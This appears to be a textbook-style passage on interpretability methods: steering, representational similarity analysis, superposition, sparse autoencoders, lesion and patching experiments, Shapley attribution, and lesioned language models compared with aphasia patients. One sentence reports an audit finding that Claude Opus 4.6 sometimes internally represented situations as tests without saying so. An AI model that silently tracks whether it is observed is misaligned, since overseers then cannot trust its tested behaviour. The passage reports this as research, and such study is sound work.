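### Shifting the activations

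To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher can change it and watch the output. The intervention adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network is running:

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

In the two-unit example, adding $-1.2$ times $w$ moves the activations from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.2, 1.6)$ and the probe's score from $1.5$ to $-1.5$. The arithmetic guarantees that the probe's output changes to "singular", so the test is to run the rest of the model from the shifted activations. If the logit of "is" rises above that of "are", the direction affects the decision. If nothing changes, the probe probably found information that the later layers don't use. Li and colleagues ran this test on their Othello model. They changed the activations so that the probes' outputs matched a different board, and the moves the model predicted were mostly legal on the new board.

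A large shift can push activations to values that no real input produces, which may garble the output, and any shift may alter other features that use the same units. Researchers therefore compare the shift's effect with that of equally long shifts in random directions. The best direction for classifying is not always the best for intervening, because a probe can rely on anything that correlates with the label. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for one label from the average for the other. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements and found that this difference of averages classified new cases about as well as other probes, and that shifting activations along it changed the model's outputs more.

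Researchers call such an intervention *steering* when its aim is to control the model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading and steering in *Representation Engineering*. They gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as an instruction to act honestly or dishonestly, and recorded the activations for both. Then they found the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most. Projecting new activations onto that direction gave a running measure of "honesty", and adding the direction to the activations during a run made honest answers more common. The prompt pairs serve the same purpose as the sentences and non-words of a language localiser, but the result is a direction through all the units instead of a list of responsive places.

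Zou and colleagues justified their approach with a distinction from *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), by the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer. On the *Sherringtonian* view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, an account of a mental ability describes particular cells, their connections and the signals that pass between them. On the *Hopfieldian* view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, it describes the space of possible states of a population of cells and how the population's activity moves through that space. Single cells matter on this view only because together they make up the space. Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view for cognition.

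On the Hopfieldian view, a direction for honesty can be a valid explanation even if nobody can say which units compute it. Steering with that direction shows that it influences the answer, but not how the model computed where a particular input falls along it. Some features that can be read also have little influence on what the model does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

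### Comparing two networks without matching their units

Two networks can represent the same things with different directions and different numbers of units, and there may be no match between their individual units. The same problem arises when comparing a person's brain with a monkey's, or a brain with a model of it. *Representational similarity analysis*, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, avoids this problem by measuring the distances between the activity patterns that different stimuli evoke in each system, then comparing those distances across systems.

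The researcher shows the same stimuli to both systems. Within each one, every stimulus $i$ produces a pattern of activations $a_i$, and the *dissimilarity matrix* lists how different the patterns are for each pair:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \text{corr}(a_i, a_j)$$

Two patterns that rise and fall together perfectly have a dissimilarity of 0, unrelated patterns have 1, and opposite patterns have 2. Suppose network A has three units, network B has four, and both receive pictures of a cat, a dog and a lorry.

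| Stimulus | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 0 |
| Dog | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 2, 0, 2 |
| Lorry | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 1, 4 |

For cat and dog in network A, subtracting each pattern's mean gives $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. Their dot product is 1 and the product of their lengths is 2, so the correlation is 0.5 and the dissimilarity is also 0.5. The same calculation applies to the other pairs.

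| Pair | Dissimilarity in A | Dissimilarity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cat and lorry | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Dog and lorry | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The last step correlates the two columns of dissimilarities. The correlation here is 0.99, so the networks arrange the three stimuli in almost the same way. A real study needs far more than three pairs, because two unrelated networks would rank three pairs in the same order one time in six. Using 92 pictures, for example, gives 4,186 pairs.

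One of the columns can also come from a theory. If a network represents numbers on a linear scale, 100 and 200 should be ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two distances should be equal. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tests such predictions on language models. It also measures how well the models tell magnitudes apart and intervenes on their activations, because a model can arrange magnitudes in an orderly way without being good at the task, or the reverse.

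The method cannot distinguish a local code, in which single units detect features, from a distributed one. When Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations, most of the single-unit detectors disappeared. But a rotation preserves the straight-line distance between any two activation patterns, so a dissimilarity matrix built from those distances would be the same before and after.

Two networks can also match because of confounds in the stimuli. If the cats and dogs in the pictures are on grass and the lorries are on roads, a network that represents only backgrounds will resemble one that represents animals. In *Obstacles to Inferring Mechanistic Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed that networks relying on different properties of the images can produce similar matrices. A match is therefore better evidence when the stimuli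 are chosen to avoid such confounds.

### More features than units

A probe can detect only the features a researcher has labeled, and a dissimilarity matrix does not identify individual features. To find features that nobody has guessed in advance, researchers need some idea of how a network stores them.

The leading idea is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are units. The word has an older and wider meaning, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) takes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In Smolensky's definition of 1990, a representation $\Psi$ is superpositional if the pattern for several things together is the sum of the patterns for each:

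$$\Psi(p_1 \text{ and } p_2) = \Psi(p_1) + \Psi(p_2)$$

Patterns can be added without interference if each feature has a direction at right angles to all the others, but a layer with $n$ units allows only $n$ such directions. If the layer represents more than $n$ features, some of them will interfere with each other.

Imagine two units that store three features, with directions at 120° to each other:

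$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

If only feature 1 is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. The dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and later units that set negative numbers to zero output the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are $(0.5, 0.87)$, and each of the two reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to $(0, 0)$, and all three features read as 0.

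The scheme therefore works as long as few features are present at once, which is usually the case. A sentence is rarely about San Francisco, and almost never about San Francisco, violins and tax law together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained tiny networks to store more features than they had units. The networks used superposition when features were rare and dropped the less important features when features were common. Superposition would also explain polysemantic units, since the first unit in the example takes part in all three features. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2023 that the more a network uses superposition, the less room it has to combine independent features freely.

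### From the visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

Neuroscience already had a method for finding directions of this kind. Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, as Hubel and Wiesel had found. In 1996 they proposed that the cortex describes each image with as few active cells as possible. They took small patches of nature photographs and looked for a set of patterns $d_1, d_2, \dots$ that could rebuild every patch $x$ as a weighted sum with mostly zero weights $z_i$. This is *sparse coding*, and its objective has two parts:

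$$\min_{d,\,z} \; \Big\| x - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Olshausen and Field also tried penalties with other shapes. The learned patterns were short edges at various angles and positions, much like the preferred stimuli of Hubel and Wiesel's cells, although the objective has no term for edges.

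The penalty is needed because the reconstruction error alone doesn't determine which features are present. In the example with two units, $d_1$ taken once reconstructs the activations $(1, 0)$ exactly. But the three directions add up to zero, so $d_1$ taken six times plus $d_2$ and $d_3$ taken five times each also gives exactly $(1, 0)$. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first reconstruction and $16\lambda$ for the second, so the method selects the first, which uses only one feature.

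A *sparse autoencoder* applies this to a network's activations. Olshausen and Field had to search for the best weights anew for each image. The autoencoder instead learns an encoder, with weights $E$ and constants $c$, that computes them in one step, and a decoder $D$ whose columns are the feature directions:

$$z = \max(0,\, Ea + c), \qquad \hat{a} = Dz$$

Training minimises $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$ over millions of recorded activations. The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than the layer has units. After training, researchers study each feature as they would a unit, by looking at the inputs that excite it most.

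The penalty also makes the weights of active features too small. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best weight for feature 1 in the example is 0.9 instead of 1, because lowering the weight slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Many newer versions therefore limit the *number* of active features, for instance by keeping the 50 largest and setting the rest to zero.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made the method popular with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which decomposed the 512 units of a very small language model into thousands of features. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

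But the reconstructions were poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when a model continued from $\hat{a}$ instead of $a$, its predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That was the effect of replacing the activations at one layer, and explaining how features in different layers interact would require replacing them at several. The features may thus clearly describe a reconstruction that leaves out much of what the model uses. Sparse autoencoders also find features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores often cannot show whether a feature reflects learned computation. Checking against such networks serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

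### Units against features

The best evidence that features were easier to interpret than units used to come from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which a single rater, one of the researchers, judged them. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 560 participants, who gave 15,720 responses about the image classifier ResNet50. The study adapted Borowski's test, using as examples nine pictures that excited a unit or feature strongly and nine that excited it very little.

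The researchers began with 80 units from 43 layers. For each unit, they took the 300 images that excited it most and decomposed the whole layer's activations on those images into ten features. They used a relative of sparse coding that has no explicit penalty but allows only positive numbers, which tends to make most weights small. They then compared the unit with the feature that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

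People answered more accurately for features than for units, especially in the deepest of the network's four blocks of layers. In the first experiment, they were correct 80.2% of the time for units in that block, and 8.2 percentage points more often for features. But some questions were too easy, because participants could answer them by recognizing the category alone. If all nine pictures that excite a unit show fish and none of the others do, a participant can pick the new fish without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. In the second experiment, the contrasting pictures came from similar categories wherever possible, and the gap in the deepest block grew to 17.1 points. A third experiment replaced four of the nine pictures on each side with synthetic ones. Accuracy fell overall, consistent with the earlier results on synthetic images, and dropped to 68.3% for units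 in the deepest block.

A revised version of the study, from 2026, reports on 481 participants and adds a second classifier, VGG16.

| Test in the revised version | Correct for units | Correct for features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In both VGG16 and ResNet50, features became clearer in deeper layers, while the clarity of units showed no reliable trend. People understood ResNet50's features better than VGG16's but found the two networks' units about equally clear. ResNet50's features were also spread over more units. Zimmermann's finding that newer networks are no easier to interpret is based on units, so it may have missed an improvement in the clarity of features.

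An explanation must also identify what affects the decision, so Colin and colleagues set a unit or feature to zero and recorded how far the logit fell. In 2024 they reported that features contributed more to the decision than units did. In the revised version, they no longer find this for ResNet50, where the average difference was 0.0002 and not statistically significant. For VGG16, they find a small advantage of 0.002 for features. The features are therefore clearer than units and matter about as much to the decision.

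The result depended on how the researchers chose the features. In the 2024 version, they also tried choosing the feature that was most often the strongest across 2,900 images for each unit (the 2,500 that excited the unit most and the 400 that excited it least), instead of only its top 300. Accuracy was then 81%, and the advantage over units was no longer significant. The test measures visual coherence, or how obviously a set of pictures belongs together, which is only a proxy for interpretability. The pictures illustrating a feature are all ones that activate it most strongly, and the butterfly unit in AlexNet also looked perfect when judged by such pictures. The results are good evidence that some directions are clearer than the units nearest to them, but weaker evidence on whether a full list of features would explain a network.

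*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) extends human tests of features to six vision models. Models whose features were active in simpler, more compressible regions of the image tended to be easier to understand. With only six models, however, the link was significant on one of three measures.

### How researchers rate sparse autoencoders now

By 2025, researchers were testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with practical tasks. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially on new kinds of request, and the team gave the method lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that the features gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods across 113 datasets. These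 results don't show that the features are wrong. A probe trained on labels for the right property doesn't need a method for discovering unlabelled properties, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction may have discarded information that the probe uses.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the DeepMind team then turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems whose solution it can measure. Anthropic's team has shifted similarly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but over the past year moved towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less and inspecting their activations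 has become more urgent.

Neither team has given up reading features from joint activity. A contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Most researchers seem to broadly agree that the method is useful for noticing things nobody thought to look for, and that they should then check its findings with other methods.

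A newer method keeps the autoencoder but replaces the list of features with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both copies received a higher reward when the rebuilt vector was closer to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported this finding. The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the vector but doesn't directly reward accuracy, so each description needs separate confirmation.

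### Are the units readable after all?

Some researchers now doubt that superposition was the right diagnosis. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the early examples that led the field to accept superposition, most of them in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1). The best-known is a unit that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this unit detects a V shape common to both.

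Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer of GoogLeNet to the network's design. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training images the same, and judged 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. When the network had fewer units, it used broader categories, such as one unit for all cars, instead of combining unrelated things.

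For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a unit's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, the rater for *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median unit of a much smaller model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures result from how a unit develops during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call it polysemantic.

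Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a unit for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The choice of which activations to include matters a good deal, because the descriptions of units in image classifiers also broke down at weak activations. Other researchers objected more strongly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

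In a technical companion that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that units are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. To test sparsity, they kept only the most strongly activated units in each layer for every token and set the others to zero. In one model, keeping 320 of 4,096 units raised the prediction error by 2.9%. This is much smaller than the loss Bushnaq described for the autoencoders of 2024, though the two figures come from different models and use different measures.

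Still, 320 units in every layer add up to thousands for a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more units that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. So even if every unit had a clear description, a complete explanation of one prediction would be longer for a larger model.

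## What does damage to a network reveal about its parts?

Tigges and colleagues lesioned a model, much as Lashley had lesioned his rats, when they set most of its units to zero and measured how much its predictions worsened. A lesion can show whether a network depends on a part for a task, which a probe cannot. Early researchers often removed units at random. Performance usually declined gradually, as Millière and Buckner (2024) recount in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, and researchers named this *graceful degradation*. Later researchers mostly removed particular units to find out what those units do.

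A researcher who removes a unit has to replace its activation with some number, because the next layer still needs an input there. The choice of number can change the result.

### What to put in a unit's place

The simplest choice is zero. Suppose unit A has an activation close to 5 for every input, while unit C has an activation of 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. A later unit combines their activations $a$ and $c$:

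$$f(2a + 3c - 9)$$

The function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. Normally $2a$ is 10, so the later unit produces 1 for singular subjects and 4 for plural ones. If a researcher sets A to zero, the sum becomes −9 or −6, and the later unit produces 0 for both singular and plural subjects. The lesion makes A look essential to grammatical number, although A carries no information about it.

The harm comes from putting the network in a state that never occurred in training, since A is never near zero on a real input. Hase and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 to methods that explain a decision by deleting parts of the input, and it applies equally to deleting parts of the network.

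Replacing A with its mean activation, 5, leaves the later unit working as before. This result is more informative about what A represents, but the zero lesion correctly showed that the network relies on A's steady contribution. Setting a unit to zero tests whether the network depends on the unit at all, while setting it to its mean tests whether the network depends on how the unit varies between inputs.

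Replacing activations with their means can also create unfamiliar states if the lesion covers several units. For example, if two units have activations $(1, 0)$ for cats and $(0, 1)$ for dogs, and both animals are equally common, the means are $(0.5, 0.5)$, a combination that neither animal produces.

*Activation patching* avoids this by taking the replacement from another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", for which it favours "Berlin". In a third run, the researcher repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. If the logit of "Paris" rises towards that of "Berlin" or passes it, the component carries information that affects the decision. The corresponding lesion is to put an activation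 from the Germany prompt into the France run.

Every inserted value now comes from a real input, though it may still form a new combination with the network's other activations. The second prompt also limits what the experiment can detect. Both prompts ask for a capital, so a component that represents this request should have nearly the same activation in both, and swapping that activation would change almost nothing. To find the component, the researcher would need a second prompt that asks for something else, such as "The currency of France is".

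These lesions target components, which makes it hard to isolate a feature spread over many units that also serve other features. Millière and Buckner describe a method that removes the feature instead. The researcher trains a linear probe to detect the feature, deletes the part of the activations that the probe uses, trains a second probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe can detect the feature. If the model then does worse at a task, it probably used that feature. Ravfogel and colleagues used a related method to alter a language model's information about whether a word was inside a relative clause, then tested how this affected its choice of verb form.

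### When another unit takes over

Even a well-chosen replacement can lead to the wrong conclusion if the network has redundant parts. Suppose units A and B can each support a task alone. Removing either one doesn't affect performance because the other still works. A researcher who lesions one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the ability.

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, dealt with this by borrowing the *Shapley value* from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. The calculation starts with every unit removed and adds the units back one at a time, in some order. Each unit gets credit for the improvement at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the network's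 performance when only the units in the set $S$ are intact, the value of unit $i$ in a network of $n$ units is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Big[ v\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big) \Big]$$

Here $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that join before $i$ in the order $R$.

Two units, A and B, can be added to the network in two orders. Performance is 0 with both units removed and 1 if at least one is intact. Whichever unit is added first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each unit a value of $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$. More generally, *Neuron Shapley* (2020) proves that units that contribute the same to every set of other units get the same value.

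However, the Shapley value does not distinguish units that can replace each other from units that must work together. If the task needs both A and B, whichever unit joins second gets all the credit, so each again has a value of one half. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) separates the two cases with an interaction term, which is the value of the pair treated as a single unit, minus the value of A when B is missing and the value of B when A is missing.

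| | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction of the pair | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

A negative interaction means that the units duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they achieve more together than separately.

If any one of 100 interchangeable units can perform a task alone, each has a value of 1/100, so a unit's low value does not show that its function is unimportant. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for a missing one, but nobody can cover for the whole string section.

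The main practical difficulty is the number of possible lesions, since a network of 20 units has $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of intact and removed units. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders in which units can be removed, or measure a few combinations and train a statistical model to predict the rest. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) used the second approach on data from the worm *C. elegans*. Other biologists had destroyed combinations of eight pairs of its sensory cells with a laser and tested whether it still moved towards various chemicals, which gave results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations. Kaufman and colleagues found that one pair, ASE, contributed most for all four chemicals they reported. Another pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, meaning that the worm did better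 on average without it. This fits separate experiments in which ASH helped the worm avoid toxins.

Keinan and colleagues first applied the method to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey and to experiments that temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) applied it to artificial networks of up to 100 elements that steered simulated agents towards food. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends it to networks with many outputs, so a unit can have a separate contribution to each one.

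### A unit that seemed harmless to remove

Fakhar and Hilgetag tested how misleading single lesions can be. They evolved a network of 19 units to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Its inputs were twelve numbers summarising two frames of the game, and each of its six output units stood for one action. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

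The researchers removed each unit in turn, then each connection. Removing unit 0 had almost no effect. Removing only one of its eleven connections, the one from the unit back to itself, lowered the score far more than removing the whole unit, and more than removing any other connection.

The wiring explains why. Unit 0 stood for "no action". The input unit −4 excited it, and unit 0's connection to itself kept this in check. Without the self-connection, unit 0 became so active that it overrode the other outputs, and the player stood still and was shot. When the researchers also cut the connection from unit −4, nothing drove unit 0 any more and the score recovered. In cats, a second brain lesion can likewise partly reverse the effect of a first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect and explain it in a similar way, as the release of one region from competition with another.

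Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders and found that unit 0 had the highest Shapley value. They traced most of this value to the unit's self-connection, and found a large negative value for the connection from unit −4. They used the values to decide where to look, but needed the recorded activity of the units involved to work out what was happening.

It is less clear that unit 0 should rank first. If units are added in random order, on average half of the others are still missing by the time a given unit is added. So although Shapley values solve the problem of spare units, they mostly describe a unit's effect in badly damaged networks, which are even further from anything that occurred in training than a network with one lesion.

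Fakhar and Hilgetag also showed that a second measure can wrongly seem to confirm the ranking from single lesions. They calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the units' activations. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. Double dissociations have the same weakness as single lesions because they also rely on removing one part at a time, as did a well-known attempt to understand a microprocessor by disabling its transistors.

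Large language models contain many redundant parts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers removed most of a model's attention heads, or many whole attention layers, with little loss. But other researchers made a model produce repetitive noise by altering a handful of units. Whether a lesion appears harmless also depends on the test. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) describe models that kept their scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, after losing 40% of their layers, although the models' next-token predictions became steadily worse as researchers removed more layers.

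### Scoring language models for aphasia

A test score shows how much damage a lesion does but not what kind. Hinton and Shallice began to study the kind of damage in 1991, when they lesioned a small network that had learned to read words. The damaged network made errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, who may read a word aloud as another with a similar meaning. Two years later, Plaut and Shallice found that damage to such networks could produce opposite deficits, a pattern called a double dissociation, even though the networks had no separate modules. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence for modules than neuropsychologists had assumed.

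These early networks were built to imitate particular patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged ordinary language models instead. They used five models of about one billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion affected one of seven sets of weights in a single layer. Four sets belong to the attention heads. The query and key weights determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, and the value and output weights determine what it carries over from them. The other three sets, named gate, up and down, belong to the feed-forward part of the layer. The researchers set either all of the chosen weights or a random 25%, 50% or 75% of them to zero.

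The damaged models answered 20 prompts from a text version of a clinical aphasia test, such as requests to describe a happy childhood memory or repeat the word "catastrophe". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms. Roll and colleagues compared the resulting 112,426 scored outputs with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech. Five-sixths of those texts came from people with aphasia.

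Feed-forward lesions produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers and attention lesions in 56.8%, but Roll and colleagues were more interested in which symptoms appeared. After feed-forward lesions, answers were more often vague, formulaic or off topic. One model wrote little except "the" after the gate weights in its first layer were destroyed. Roll and colleagues associate attention lesions with problems of fluency and word form, such as invented near-words.

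That contrast is real on average but small. Between lesions of the same model, layer and severity, the largest difference was in unclear meaning, which was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage. A classifier given the symptoms from one lesion, in a model it had not been trained on, identified the kind of damage only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. False starts were also one percentage point more common after feed-forward damage, which doesn't fit the contrast because they count as a fluency symptom. A second language model's scores for a sample of the answers also differed between the two kinds of lesion, but not in the same symptoms. There is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of damage have different effects, but much weaker evidence about what those differences are.

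Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Missing word endings and function words such as "the" were most common after damage to the very first layers, and several symptoms of unclear or wrong meaning peaked in the first half of the model. Problems with word form and fluency peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues speculate that the early layers settle meaning and grammar while later ones handle the details of putting them into text. However, word-form problems were very rare, so their peak is based on few cases.

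Redundancy may also be relevant to these results. In a model with seven billion weights, damaging single layers produced no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, repetition appeared in 41% of answers after they removed a quarter of the gate weights, compared with 2% after they removed a quarter of the key weights. One would expect this if the layers of a larger model can substitute for each other, but they tested too few lesions at this size to establish that.

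The most useful comparison between the models' symptoms and those of patients also includes models without lesions. For each group of symptoms, the table shows the average percentage of texts in which a symptom of that group appeared. It covers only longer stretches of connected text.

| Symptom group | AphasiaBank narratives | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
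| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Word form | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, straying off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The lesioned models repeated themselves and strayed from the subject much more than people did, but so did the intact ones. The models probably repeated themselves mainly because they always chose the token with the highest logit, which often makes small models loop. With more varied token selection and a repetition penalty, the loops largely disappeared. The table also shows that the average lesion did little visible harm to connected text. Part of the gap between models and people therefore arises because doctors had diagnosed the patients based on their symptoms, while nobody had selected the lesions for their effects.

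A smaller comparison avoids some of this. It used 306 human texts and 255 model texts that speech-language pathologists had annotated. Fifty of the human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the model texts did. In people, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in models. Roll and colleagues conclude that the human syndromes result from how the brain learns and processes language, and that not every damaged language system would show them.

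The objection about unfamiliar states also applies here. If a researcher sets all of a head's query weights to zero, for example, the head gives every available token the same weight, which it would hardly ever do otherwise. Roll and colleagues repeated some lesions with the mean of the weights instead of zero and got similar results. But positive and negative weights nearly cancel out, so the replacement values had about 0.2% of the magnitude of the weights they replaced, and the check nearly repeated the original lesion. The researchers describe their lesions as a stress test, not a record of what each part normally does.

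### Placing a model's errors on a map of the brain

Fridriksson and colleagues reached a more favourable view of the likeness to patients. Their method has three steps:

1. They took stroke patients who had named pictures or completed sentences, and sorted each patient's errors into six types. "Goat" for a picture of a sheep is a semantic error, for example, and "sheeb" is a phonemic one. A statistical model then learned to predict, from the share of each type, how much damage the patient had in each of 24 brain regions.
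2. They gave the same tests to a model of 13 billion weights that accepts images, after damaging one of its 40 layers. They didn't delete weights but multiplied a random selection of them by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise.
3. They fed the damaged model's errors into the statistical model, as if they had come from a patient, and obtained a predicted brain lesion. They compared this with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar.

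The patient database included 410 people, but only 214 had usable data for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. The predicted lesion matched the five similar patients better than five random patients in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion. On average, the correlation rose only slightly, by 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

This test can reveal little about how the language model is organised. The statistical model had learned from these same patients which errors tend to go with which lesions, so its prediction for any mixture of errors should resemble the lesions of patients with a similar mixture, wherever the errors came from. Even an invented list of errors should pass more often than chance, as long as it looked roughly human. Fridriksson and colleagues did not report a control with invented errors.

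They do raise a related doubt about another result. The predicted damage lay more in the brain's lower language pathway when the language model made mostly semantic errors, and more in the upper one when it made mostly phonemic errors. The patients' errors already follow this division, so the pattern may come entirely from the human data. Two of the researchers part-own companies that hold patents on the technique.

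The errors are more informative than the maps because they don't depend on the human statistics. Moderate noise mainly caused semantic and unrelated errors, and under heavy noise the model often gave no answer. Semantic errors were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20. Phonemic errors were much rarer than in patients. Fridriksson and colleagues attribute this to tokens, because people assemble a word from sounds, whereas a language model mostly selects whole words or large pieces of them. Roll and colleagues also found few errors of word form.

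### Searching for a Broca lesion

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reverses the procedure by starting with a type of aphasia and searching for a lesion that would produce it. The researchers first trained a classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts to recognise ordinary speech, the halting speech of Broca's aphasia, the fluent but incoherent speech of Wernicke's aphasia, and a combined class for two milder types. A fifth class contained 259 outputs that only a broken machine would produce, such as endless loops and stray brackets.

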